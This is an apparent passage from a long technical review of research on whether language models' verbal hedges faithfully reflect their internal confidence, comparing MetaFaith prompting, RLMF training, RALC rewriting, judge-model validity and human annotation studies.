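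A plot of average decisiveness at each level of confidence would largely show whether MetaFaith improves the match between the two or only makes models more cautious in general. General caution would move the line down but leave it flat, while a better match would make it slope upwards more steeply than with the basic prompt. The plot would require no new experiments, because Liu and colleagues needed both values for every answer to calculate cMFG.

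### Comparison with training

Prompts take little compute and work without access to a model's weights. Training takes more, but it can reward a model directly for matching its stated confidence to its intrinsic confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (June 2026) compares one such training method, RLMF, with MetaFaith. Five of MetaFaith's six authors also wrote this paper, so the comparison isn't an independent test of either method.

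RLMF first fine-tunes the model to attach a numerical confidence score to each sentence it writes. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes several responses to the same question, and their agreement serves as the estimate of its intrinsic confidence. The reward depends mainly on how well the stated scores match that estimate, but also on correct answers, factual calibration and the right format.

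The metacognitive step asks the model to predict how faithful its scores were. If they were close enough to the estimate for 6 of 10 sentences, its actual performance is 0.6. The quality of its prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted performance − actual performance)²

For responses that are more faithful than average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z. This multiplier would be 2 for a prediction of 0.6, 1.91 for an overconfident prediction of 0.9, and 1.64 even for a prediction of 0. Since all three multipliers are well above 1, some of RLMF's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning could come from the extra weight on faithful responses rather than from better self-assessment.

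The training set consists of 2,000 PopQA questions, chosen using the model's own ratings of how well its wording fits its confidence. Half are the questions it rates highest, and half are those it rates lowest. After training, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the numerical scores as hedges.

The RLMF paper also includes a fine-tuning baseline, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). This method, from *Teaching language models to faithfully express their uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025), fine-tunes models on answers with hedges added through simple sentence templates. The scores below are averages over ten datasets.

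| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| FUT | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-assessment | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF, numerical scores | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

RLMF beats MetaFaith by 0.15 for Llama and 0.20 for Qwen3 when both express confidence in words. The benefits of training on PopQA carried over to the other datasets, including maths problems. RLMF also preserved the models' accuracy, whereas MetaFaith lowered it from 0.31 to 0.28 for Llama and from 0.55 to 0.51 for Qwen3. The RLMF paper criticises metacognitive prompting for reducing accuracy, but nine of the 14 models in the original experiment became more accurate.

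The table's Llama scores are supposed to use cMFG*, a revised metric that doesn't penalise a model for having a narrow range of confidence, but all ten dataset scores in the MetaFaith row are identical to those Liu and colleagues published in 2025 with the original cMFG. The original Llama model's scores match their best-per-dataset scores, so that row apparently isn't the model without an uncertainty prompt. If the researchers copied both rows and scored only RLMF with the revised metric, part of the gap between MetaFaith and RLMF could come from the change of metric.

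The Qwen3 results appear to be new. Most of MetaFaith's average gain on Qwen3 comes from ARC-Challenge, where the score rose from 0.07 to 0.70. On the other nine datasets, the average rose only from 0.59 to 0.62. MetaFaith made no difference on PopQA and lowered the score by 0.10 on both SimpleQA and the maths dataset UMWP. FUT scored higher than MetaFaith on average but reduced Qwen3's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.38.

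The evidence that expressed confidence tracks intrinsic confidence is stronger for RLMF. The RLMF paper plots expressed confidence against intrinsic confidence on PopQA and finds that the method works about equally well at all confidence levels, while the original models and FUT do poorly when confidence is low. A model that always expressed medium confidence couldn't produce this result, because its faithfulness would fall towards both ends of the scale.

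The paper also applies MetaFaith to three larger commercial models, which, unlike most of the models in the original experiment, can reason before they answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61, all below the two trained 8B models. GPT-5's score falls within the range of 0.60 to 0.64 that the best short prompts had achieved for it and two similar models, although the metrics may differ.

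Steering is another alternative to prompting. In *Calibrating verbal uncertainty as a linear feature to reduce hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) adjust the model's internal representation of verbal uncertainty as it writes, which requires access to the model's weights.

### Comparison with rewriting

In RLMF, a second model chooses the hedges after the first has stated its confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (RALC), from May 2026, goes further by leaving the original model unchanged. It shares no authors with MetaFaith.

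In its main experiment, RALC samples 20 answers to each question, groups them by meaning and takes an answer from the largest group. It then estimates the confidence of that answer from the share of answers in the largest group, the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or how confident the answer sounds to three judge models. A correction fitted on 30% of the dataset adjusts this estimate to match how often such answers are right. RALC looks up the five hedges whose perceived confidence is closest to the adjusted value, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer.

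This procedure aims at factual calibration. Suppose 19 of 20 answers agree, but answers with that level of agreement are right only 60% of the time. RALC would rewrite an unhedged statement to sound about 60% confident. That would help a reader decide how much to trust the answer, but it would make the wording less faithful to the model's own confidence of 95%. The paper defines "faithfulness" differently, as how little a reader would have to revise their belief after learning whether the answer was correct.

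Across five open models, the version that uses the largest group's share reduced the paper's measure of unfaithfulness by 22% on MMLU and by 66% on both SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA. It also reduced calibration error by 45% to 59%. These figures compare the rewritten answers with the originals, which the models gave without being asked to hedge.

RALC also did better than a prompt that told the models to hedge, as measured by calibration, the RALC paper's own measure of faithfulness and how well the answer's content was preserved. The paper charts this comparison without exact figures. More importantly, the prompt is the plain hedging instruction from Yona and colleagues, not a metacognitive one, and the paper doesn't mention MetaFaith, so its results don't show whether rewriting beats a metacognitive system prompt. A fair test of faithful calibration would have to score both against intrinsic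 confidence.

In one of RALC's controls, the rewriting model received the target confidence but no list of matching hedges, and its wording followed the target much less closely than with the list. In MetaFaith, adding a hedge list to the metacognitive description raised the average score by only about 0.02. The difference is probably because RALC has already determined how confident the answer should sound and only needs to find the right phrase, whereas a model prompted with MetaFaith must first work out its own confidence, which a list of phrases can't help it do.

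## What human readers make of the answers

In the experiments described so far, a judge model rated how confident each answer sounded. But the prompts are meant to help people, who may interpret a hedge differently from the judge model or not care about it. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a small preference study and compared the judge model's ratings with human ratings.

### The annotation study

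The annotators were three graduate students who work with language models. The questions came from PopQA, SciQ, UMWP and MMLU, apparently ten from each, and GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B answered all of them, which made 120 comparisons. In each comparison, an annotator saw the question and two sets of three answers from the same model. The model wrote one set with the basic prompt alone and the other with a MetSens+Hedge system prompt added. The order and names of the sets were random. Annotators chose the set that communicated the model's confidence or uncertainty in a more "helpful, reliable, and informative" way.

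The MetaFaith answers won 83% of the time, counting only "absolute wins", which probably means ties didn't count as wins. With 120 comparisons, chance alone could move the figure by about 7 percentage points in either direction, and somewhat more if all three models answered the same 40 questions.

The paper is inconsistent about what MetaFaith was compared with. Its abstract mentions a win rate over "original generations", which sounds like answers without any uncertainty prompt. In the introduction, main text and appendix, the comparison is with the basic prompt. The appendix describes the procedure in detail, so the abstract is almost certainly loosely worded. The basic prompt is a harder comparison than no uncertainty prompt, because it already asks for hedging. An even harder comparison was available for Gemini, since the human prompt had done about as well as MetaFaith outside HaluEval,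 but the annotators didn't see answers to that prompt.

Agreement between the annotators was 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters here because two annotators choosing at random, each picking MetaFaith 83% of the time, would disagree in only about 28% of comparisons (2 × 0.83 × 0.17). An alpha of 0.89 means the actual disagreement was about a ninth of that, or 3%. On these assumptions, all three annotators made the same choice in roughly 114 of the 120 comparisons.

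That is remarkably high for a question about which answers are more helpful. It suggests that the two sets differed in some obvious way. The hedges are the most likely candidate, because phrases like "highly likely" and "about even" are easy to spot. The annotators also knew the purpose of the study and had practised on 12 other examples, so the random names and order may not have hidden which answers came from MetaFaith.

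### What a preference can show

The study shows that these three readers liked how MetaFaith answers communicate confidence. It is much weaker evidence that the answers were faithful, because faithfulness depends on the model's intrinsic confidence, which readers can't see.

Three answers from each set give readers only a rough idea of a model's confidence. If a model names three different producers of *Yuva* without hedging, anyone can tell that its confidence is low. But a model with a confidence of 0.8 has about a 50% chance of giving the same answer three times (0.8³ = 0.51), and will then look as consistent as a model with a confidence of 1. Annotators could perhaps catch a model stating a wild guess as fact, but they couldn't tell whether "highly likely" or "probably" described its confidence better.

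They may also have relied on their own knowledge of the subject. A graduate student knows the answers to many school science questions, and could easily find the set with more correct answers more "reliable". Since the system prompt sometimes changes a model's answers as well as its wording, this could have helped or hurt MetaFaith.

The main alternative explanation is that annotators prefer answers with explicit hedges, whether or not the hedges match the model's confidence. Researchers could test this by randomly shuffling the hedges among the MetaFaith answers. Each phrase would appear as often as before but would no longer depend on the model's confidence. If annotators still preferred the shuffled answers to the basic ones 83% of the time, the preference would have nothing to do with faithfulness.

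### How well the judge matches human ratings

The faithfulness scores depend on the judge rating decisiveness much as people would. Two papers checked this, each using one set of short answers and one set of longer texts.

For the short answers, Liu and colleagues rewrote each of 300 answers from early PopQA experiments to include a hedge from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey of probability words, which is also the source of MetaFaith's hedge list. They compared the judge's score for the whole answer with the average rating that people had given the hedge. Because people rated only the hedges and not the answers, the test assumes that a word like "probably" sounds equally confident in every sentence.

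The longer texts came from *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024). They cover several subjects, and people had rated how assertive each whole text was. The second test is therefore more direct, although its texts are less like the one-line answers in most of the faithfulness experiments.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* repeated both tests in 2026 with a newer judge, because Google was retiring the old one. The table gives the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and the rank correlation.

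| Judge | Texts | Correlation | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 300 short answers | 0.665 | 0.643 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 800 longer texts | 0.680 | 0.663 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2026) | 300 short answers | 0.884 | 0.869 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2026) | 759 longer texts | 0.629 | 0.530 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. The 2025 judge, which produced the original MetaFaith results, accounts for about 44% of the variation in human ratings on short answers. The 2026 judge accounts for 78%, but does slightly worse than the 2025 judge on longer texts. Liu and colleagues chose their judge and its instructions by comparing seven models and several prompts on these same texts, so their correlations are probably a little too high. They are still much higher than the 0.210 that Yona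 and colleagues' scoring method achieved on the short answers.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate scores. A judge that rated every text 0.2 too high would have a perfect correlation and still distort every faithfulness score. The mean squared error would reveal this, but the value of 0.635 that Liu and colleagues report for the longer texts can't be on the 0-to-1 scale. It would mean a typical error of 0.80, when a judge that scored every text 0.5 could never be off by more than 0.50. The value would make sense if they first rescaled both sets of ratings to have the same average and spread, because the error is then 2 × (1 − correlation), which is 0.64 for a correlation of 0.68. But rescaling also removes any general tendency to score too high or too low, so the error could no longer detect it.

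The 2026 errors correspond to scores that are typically off by 0.14 on short answers and 0.19 on longer texts. Averaging faithfulness doesn't cancel out random errors of this size, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low both widen the gap between decisiveness and confidence. On short answers, these errors would lower a perfectly faithful model's faithfulness by roughly 0.1.

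The judge's correlation can also depend on how many texts it scores per request. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model tested in the 2026 paper, had a correlation on short answers of 0.44 when it scored one text at a time and 0.83 when it scored 20 in one request. The larger model used for the paper's main results had nearly the same correlation either way (0.87 and 0.88).

### Two meanings of decisiveness

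The two tests may also measure different things. The survey values behind the short answers are probabilities, which fits the definition of decisiveness that Yona and colleagues introduced. The longer texts are rated for assertiveness, or how forcefully a text makes its case. Probability and assertiveness usually go together for phrases like "probably" and "almost certain", but they diverge for phrases that express disbelief. "There is almost no chance that Rahman produced *Yuva*" is forceful, so it should be rated as highly assertive, but a reader who trusts it will put the probability that he produced the film near zero.

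The judge's instructions mix the two scales. The task is to rate "linguistic assertiveness", but several of the example ratings are close to the survey's probabilities. One example with the phrase "are likely to play key roles" is rated 0.267, while the survey value for "likely" is 0.71. A judge can't follow both scales, which could be why the newer model improved so much on the survey-based test but not on the other, although the papers don't examine this.

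### The judge and the prompt share an answer key

The hedge list and the judge's examples overlap in a way that could favour MetaFaith. Four phrases have almost the same values in both.

| Phrase | Value in the MetSens+Hedge list | Rating in the judge's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| little chance | 0.1285 | 0.129 |
| we doubt | 0.2237 | 0.224 |
| about even | 0.5068 | 0.506 |
| probably | 0.6868 | 0.689 |

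The overlap affects both the original and later results, because the judge's instructions in Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper contain the same four ratings as those in the 2026 paper on reasoning models. Both sets of instructions also rank eight more phrases from the list in pairs, with "likely" rated more assertive than "probable", for instance. In total, 12 of the 17 phrases on the list appear in the instructions.

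Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.69. With the hedge list, it writes "probably", the judge rates this at 0.69, and the answer gets a perfect faithfulness score. Without the list, it might write "I'm fairly confident", for which the judge has no example. If the judge rates this at 0.80, faithfulness falls to 0.89. The list therefore raises the score by 0.11, even if readers understand both phrases the same way.

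Some of that improvement could be real, because a model that follows the list uses words roughly as the survey's respondents understood them. But a better match with the judge's examples would raise the score even if communication were no clearer.

The overlap matters more for the HedgeOnly control, which consists mainly of the list, than for MetSens, which has no list. If the shared values raise HedgeOnly's score, the list will look more useful than it is, and comparing HedgeOnly with MetSens will understate the value of the metacognitive description. Comparing HedgeOnly with MetSens+Hedge is safer because both include the list.

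The short-answer test of the judge has a similar weakness because it reuses the same survey. The judge's instructions give "probably" a value of about 0.69, and the test then checks whether the judge scores "probably" at about 0.69. Part of the 0.884 correlation may therefore reflect how well Gemini 2.5 Flash follows its instructions rather than how well it interprets hedges.

The simplest check would be to score the existing answers again with a judge whose instructions contain none of the listed phrases. If the score for MetSens+Hedge fell much more than the score for MetSens, the overlap had been inflating it. Researchers could also give models a new list containing only phrases that the judge's instructions don't mention, such as "we believe" and "better than even". The best test would be to have people read the answers and estimate how likely each claim is to be true, which would measure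 decisiveness without the judge.

### Readers differ

Even if the ratings came from people, the hedge list would not show how much they disagree about what a hedge means, because it gives only their average. The survey average for "about even" is 0.507, so at least one person must have read this seemingly precise phrase as something other than 50%. Vaguer phrases like "we believe" probably divide readers more.

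A score based on the average reader hides this disagreement. Suppose half of all readers take "probably" to mean 55% and half take it to mean 83%. The average is 69%, so a model with a confidence of 0.69 gets a perfect faithfulness score for using the word. But every reader misjudges the model's confidence by 0.14, so the average of their individual scores is 0.86. The score for the average reader can never be lower than the average of individual readers' scores, so disagreement either inflates the published scores or leaves them unchanged.

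*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* proposes treating perceived confidence as a distribution over readers. It uses a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The mean, α/(α + β), is the confidence that readers perceive on average. The sum α + β, called the concentration, is higher when readers agree more. For example, two phrases can both have a mean of 0.69, but readers' estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.14 if the concentration is 10 and about 0.05 if it is 100. The phrase with the higher concentration is the better choice for a writer who wants to be understood, but the averages alone don't show this difference.

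The proposed Beta distribution can't represent the two groups of readers in the example above, because it can have two peaks only if they are at 0 and 1. The paper also uses three small language models in place of people. Each model rates a statement three times, and the paper fits the distribution to the nine scores. Some of the spread comes from a model giving the same text different ratings, rather than from differences between readers. Models trained on similar text may also agree with each other more than people do. The paper compares these models with a human-rated benchmark, but a model can match the average human rating without reproducing the disagreement among people.

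Liu and colleagues cite research showing that the use of hedges varies with culture, language and context, and they note that their own experiments were only in English. Readers may therefore differ systematically, and a prompt whose hedges suit one group may mislead another.

### Whether hedges change what people do

The annotators in the MetaFaith study judged the wording of answers but didn't have to act on the answers. A hedge is meant to make people check doubtful answers without making them distrust good ones.

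*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedges affect people's reliance on AI answers. In the experiment, 404 participants answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

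This could matter for MetaFaith, because most phrases on its hedge list are impersonal. Only "we believe" and "we doubt" use the first person, and both are plural. If the result carries over, "I'm not sure" might do more to prevent overreliance than a phrase from the list with the same perceived probability. Faithfulness scores would not reflect this difference, because two phrases with the same decisiveness count as equivalent.

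*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing faithful wording. It measured the gap between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's internal confidence, which is similar to a faithfulness score with people as the judges. With the models' default explanations, people overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, the gap narrowed and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

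This is good evidence that faithful wording would help readers. It doesn't show that a metacognitive prompt can produce such wording, because the researchers, not the model, matched the explanations to the model's confidence. Length may also have affected the annotation study. A hedged sentence is longer than a bare name, so annotators may have preferred MetaFaith's answers partly because they were longer.

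Liu and colleagues warn designers not to assume that better wording solves overreliance. Researchers could test this directly by asking people to accept or reject answers written with the basic prompt, with MetaFaith, and with MetaFaith's hedges shuffled between questions. If the hedges carry useful information, people should reject more wrong answers with the original hedges than with the shuffled ones, while accepting at least as many correct answers.

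## Whether a hedge keeps the same meaning for the model

Faithfulness scores are based on what people take hedges to mean. If a model writes "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.9, its score suffers, because most readers take the word to express more doubt than that. A reader who knew how the model used the word could still learn something from it, if the model used it consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026) tests whether models use hedges consistently in this way and whether a metacognitive system prompt changes how they use them. Both of its authors also worked on MetaFaith.

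### Marker internal confidence

The study's central quantity is marker internal confidence (MIC), the average intrinsic confidence a model has when it uses a given hedge:

MIC = sum of the model's confidence in each sentence with the hedge / number of such sentences

The researchers calculate it separately for each model and dataset, and estimate confidence from 20 further answers, as in the MetaFaith experiments.

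Suppose a model answering trivia questions writes "probably" in four sentences, with confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, so the MIC of "probably" is 0.70. It writes "possibly" in three sentences, with confidences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, for a MIC of 0.50. On science questions, the MIC is 0.95 for "probably" and 0.90 for "possibly". "Probably" ranks higher on both sets, but both values rise on science questions and the gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05, so the two words indicate nearly the same confidence there.

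The study looks for four properties:

- **Stability within a task.** The researchers use a hedge's MIC on one half of a dataset to predict the model's confidence in each sentence with that hedge in the other half. The average miss is the in-domain error.
- **Stability across tasks.** The cross-domain error is the same, but the MIC comes from a different dataset. A second measure is how much each hedge's MIC varies between datasets.
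- **Order.** A rank correlation compares the order of the hedges on each pair of datasets.
- **Distinctness.** This is the spread of the hedges' MICs within a dataset, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the example it is 0.17 for trivia and 0.03 for science.

Two more measures correlate each hedge's MIC across datasets with the model's accuracy and with its cMFG.

### What 13 models did

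The researchers tested three Gemini models, three versions of GPT-5, five sizes of Qwen3 and two Llama models on 11 datasets. They turned reasoning off, or set it to the minimum where it couldn't be turned off. A system prompt asked for brief answers with at most one hedge per sentence. Another language model then extracted the hedges and merged variants such as "possible" and "possibly". The researchers kept hedges that appeared at least ten times and counted the absence of a hedge as a separate marker.

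The averages below are simple averages over the 13 models.

| Measure | Average | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-domain error | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Cross-domain error | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Variation of each hedge between datasets | 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Spread between hedges within a dataset | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Rank correlation | 0.73 | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Rank correlation without unhedged sentences | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.80 |
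| Correlation with accuracy | 0.52 | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation with cMFG | −0.07 | −0.66 to 0.68 |

Hedges are a fairly good guide to confidence within a task and a worse one across tasks. The published values for Qwen3 32B show how far a word can drift:

| Hedge | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
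| presumably | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The model is more confident when it writes "possibly" on a science question than when it writes "probably" about an obscure film. A reader can't learn much from either word without knowing how hard the questions are for the model. But the choice of word isn't arbitrary, since "possibly" has a lower MIC than "probably" on each of the 11 datasets.

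Hedges have higher MICs on easier datasets, and this correlation with accuracy is consistent with this interpretation. But hedges placed at random would show the same correlation, because a model's answers agree more often when the questions are easy.

Much of the rank correlation of 0.73 comes from the unhedged sentences, so it is weaker evidence of a consistent order among hedges than it seems. If a model were always most confident when it didn't hedge, and the order of its hedges were random, the expected rank correlation would still be 0.75 with two hedges and 0.43 with five. When the researchers left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, and they conclude that the consistent order among hedges is weak.

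Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, ran a similar test on seven models and seven datasets, using accuracy instead of confidence. If a model was right on 70% of the answers in which it wrote "fairly certain", the phrase had a value of 0.70. These values were again stable within a dataset but changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21. Larger models were more consistent in both studies, though in the 2026 study their hedges were no easier to tell apart than those of smaller models.

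### How small is the spread?

The small spread between hedges is weaker evidence that models fail to distinguish them than the 2026 paper suggests. The nine phrases with values above 0.5 on MetaFaith's hedge list, together with a plain statement at 1.0, have a spread of 0.19, so a model that used them exactly as the survey's respondents understood them would look average in the 2026 study. The full list has a spread of about 0.65, but it includes phrases such as "highly unlikely", which a model has little reason to attach to its own answer. The drift between tasks is stronger evidence against the models.

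The system prompt may also have narrowed the spread. It tells the model to hedge its answer and to "Provide only your hedged answer", whether or not the model is uncertain, although the paper describes it as asking for hedges when the model is uncertain. Qwen3 32B, for example, wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, although its confidence was 1.00. Forced hedges like this raise the MICs of all hedges and bring them closer together. They may also help explain why hedges with high MICs tend to be the least faithful by human standards. Readers on average take "likely" to mean about 0.71, so the word understates the model's confidence when that confidence is 0.96.

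The confidence estimate also has a problem, because the judge in this study checks the whole hedged sentence against the further answers, and a weak claim is harder to contradict than a strong one. In the MetaFaith experiments, the judge removed hedges before checking. An answer that names someone else contradicts "It was Brent", but arguably not "It was possibly Brent". Qwen3 32B got a confidence of 1.00 for "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", although its MIC for "uncertain" on that dataset was 0.35. The further answers may have named other cities, or they may have been just as uncertain. If the judge often treats weak claims this way, the weakest hedges get MICs that are too high, and all the hedges look more alike than they are. The judge agreed with human annotators on 98% of 300 examples, but the annotators had the same instruction, so the check couldn't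 reveal this problem.

### The test with a metacognitive system prompt

The researchers repeated the experiment on four models with a metacognitive system prompt. This prompt contains no hedge list and is identical to the standard prompt except for an opening sentence, which tells the model that it has "high metacognitive sensitivity" and excellent awareness of its own confidence. The comparison is cleaner than most in the MetaFaith experiments.

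Each cell gives the result with the standard prompt, then with the metacognitive one.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-domain error | 0.11, 0.12 | 0.16, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.13 | 0.11, 0.13 |
| Cross-domain error | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.15, 0.18 | 0.13, 0.16 |
| Variation between datasets | 0.33, 0.34 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.16, 0.22 |
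| Spread between hedges | 0.22, 0.15 | 0.29, 0.13 | 0.18, 0.11 | 0.17, 0.12 |
| Rank correlation | 0.86, 0.81 | 0.46, 0.46 | 0.85, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.79 |
| Correlation with accuracy | 0.47, 0.43 | 0.69, 0.66 | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.66, 0.61 |
| Correlation with cMFG | 0.35, 0.29 | 0.30, 0.09 | −0.24, −0.41 | −0.11, −0.32 |

The researchers conclude that the prompt left stability and ranking largely unchanged, which is roughly right, although the in-domain error rose a little for every model. The ranking result is weak evidence about the hedges themselves because it includes unhedged sentences. With those sentences excluded, the same four models had rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.47 under the standard prompt.

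The clearest change is that the spread between hedges fell for all four models when they were told that they knew their own uncertainty well. By this measure, the hedges became harder to tell apart. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison has no error margins. For Qwen3 32B, the spread fell by 0.05, but it also varies between 0.16 and 0.22 depending on the minimum number of times a hedge must appear. Llama's fall of 0.16 is larger than any change produced by varying that minimum.

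The correlation with cMFG also fell for all four models. It was already negative for the two Qwen3 models, and the prompt made it more negative. These models tended to be less faithful by human standards on datasets where their hedges accompanied high confidence. Each hedge's correlation is based on at most 11 datasets, so it could easily shift by chance.

This correlation doesn't measure whether the prompt made the models more faithful, and the paper gives no cMFG scores for the test. It relies on the gains in the MetaFaith experiments, which may not carry over to a single added sentence because the main prompts in those experiments were longer and included a hedge list. The paper's limitations section also says that metacognitive prompting can "somewhat improve MIC results", but the table shows no such improvement.

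### How faithfulness can rise while hedges converge

Even if the prompt did improve faithfulness as human readers would score it, that would not contradict the result for the spread. cMFG scores each answer on a human scale, while the spread compares the average confidence behind different words. The two can move in opposite directions, as another invented example shows.

Suppose a model gives 100 one-sentence answers, 80 with a confidence of 0.8 and 20 with a confidence of 0.4. With the standard prompt, it writes "possibly", which the judge rates at 0.4, in 10 of the less confident answers and states the other 90 without a hedge. With the metacognitive prompt, it hedges every answer, choosing at random between "probably" (rated 0.69) and "likely" (rated 0.71).

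| | Standard prompt | Metacognitive prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness when confidence is 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Faithfulness when confidence is 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average of the two levels | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| MICs | 0.40 ("possibly"), 0.76 (no hedge) | 0.72 (both hedges) |

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* points out that faithfulness metrics don't penalise a model for repeating the same few hedges. The faithfulness score rises even though the wording no longer shows which answers are doubtful.

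This general caution could explain much of MetaFaith's gain, and it would produce a smaller spread. But the spread can also shrink when a model communicates its confidence better. Suppose a model first uses only a plain statement, with a MIC of 0.95, and "possibly", with a MIC of 0.45. The spread is 0.36. If it then adds four hedges at 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, the spread falls to 0.24, although readers can now distinguish six levels of confidence instead of two. Knowing how many hedges each model used under the two prompts, and the MIC of each hedge, would help to show which happened.

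The researchers instead suggest that the prompt changes surface wording while MICs "fail to track this change", which points to a decoupling between wording and internal confidence. Their data are compatible with this, but MIC is an average of agreement between answers, grouped by the words the model chose, so it doesn't directly measure anything inside the model. In the example above, the model's confidence in every answer stays the same, and the MICs change only because the model distributes its hedges differently. MICs therefore can't show whether the wording has stopped reflecting the internal signal, or whether it ever did.

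Another possibility is that models have their own scales and the prompt pushes them towards a human one. A model that normally writes "perhaps" at a confidence of 0.9 might start to imitate a careful human speaker, which would improve its score with human readers but make its own use of hedges less consistent. If the change were complete, "probably" should settle near 0.69 and the spread should be close to the human figure of 0.19, but the observed spreads are 0.11 to 0.15. The prompt also doesn't give models a human scale to follow. At most, it seems to have disturbed the models' own usage without replacing it with human usage, although the way the confidence estimate treats weak claims could be hiding some of the spread.

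A test with the hedge list would separate these readings better, because the list gives the model an explicit human scale. The researchers also suggest the reverse, prompting a model with examples based on its own MICs. One set of examples would probably not be enough, since the MIC of "possibly" for Qwen3 32B ranges from 0.24 to 0.89 across datasets. RLMF avoids this problem because it can always map the same numerical score to the same group of hedges.

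## Tests on reasoning models

Liu and colleagues wrote that MetaFaith "works with any instruction-following LLM", but the models in their main experiment answered without a long reasoning trace. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin, Liu and Cohan, June 2026) tested the perception prompt and a MetSens+Hedge system prompt on two reasoning models. Neither prompt made the models more faithful on average. To run this test, the researchers had to change how faithfulness is measured, which affects how much the result can show.

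### Why answer-level scoring fails on a trace

The original method checks each assertion in an answer against 20 further answers. This works for "Obama was born in 1961", because every further answer also names a year. But a reasoning trace can include assertions that other traces don't address. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace in which a model tries to identify the Athenian reformer who set up the council of 500. The model recalls that Solon introduced a council of 400, writes "So maybe it wasn't Solon", and eventually settles on Cleisthenes. Another trace might reach Cleisthenes without mentioning Solon, but this omission wouldn't show that the model was unsure whether Solon introduced a council of 400.

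Traces also vary in the number and order of their steps, and a sentence such as "So maybe it wasn't Solon" makes sense only with the sentences before it. One score for the whole trace would hide a change from doubt to certainty.

Gani and colleagues therefore split each trace at its blank lines and score every piece as a step. A judge model rates the decisiveness of the whole step, without extracting assertions first. A step's faithfulness is still one minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence, and a trace's faithfulness is the average over its steps. Every step counts equally, so the conclusion of a 147-step trace has less than 1% of the weight.

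Many reasoning steps make no claim. The judge's instructions include an example that consists of two questions and has a decisiveness rating of 0.011. A step such as "What if n is even?" could therefore get a very low decisiveness score even though it expresses no doubt.

### Three estimates of confidence in a step

The researchers estimate the model's confidence in each step in three ways.

**Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC)** combines token probabilities with hidden states, which are the model's internal numerical representations of the text. It compares the hidden states of a step with those of the previous step and keeps only the strong links between them. The probabilities of the tokens that have such links give the step a local confidence, q. RCC then blends this with the value carried over from earlier steps:

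p = 0.4 × q + 0.6 × previous p

If four steps have local confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, their RCC values are 0.90, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.78. The blending reflects the idea that an early doubt should weaken confidence in later steps. But a model that hedged only the third step, in exact proportion to its local confidence, would lose 0.30 on that step and 0.12 on the next.

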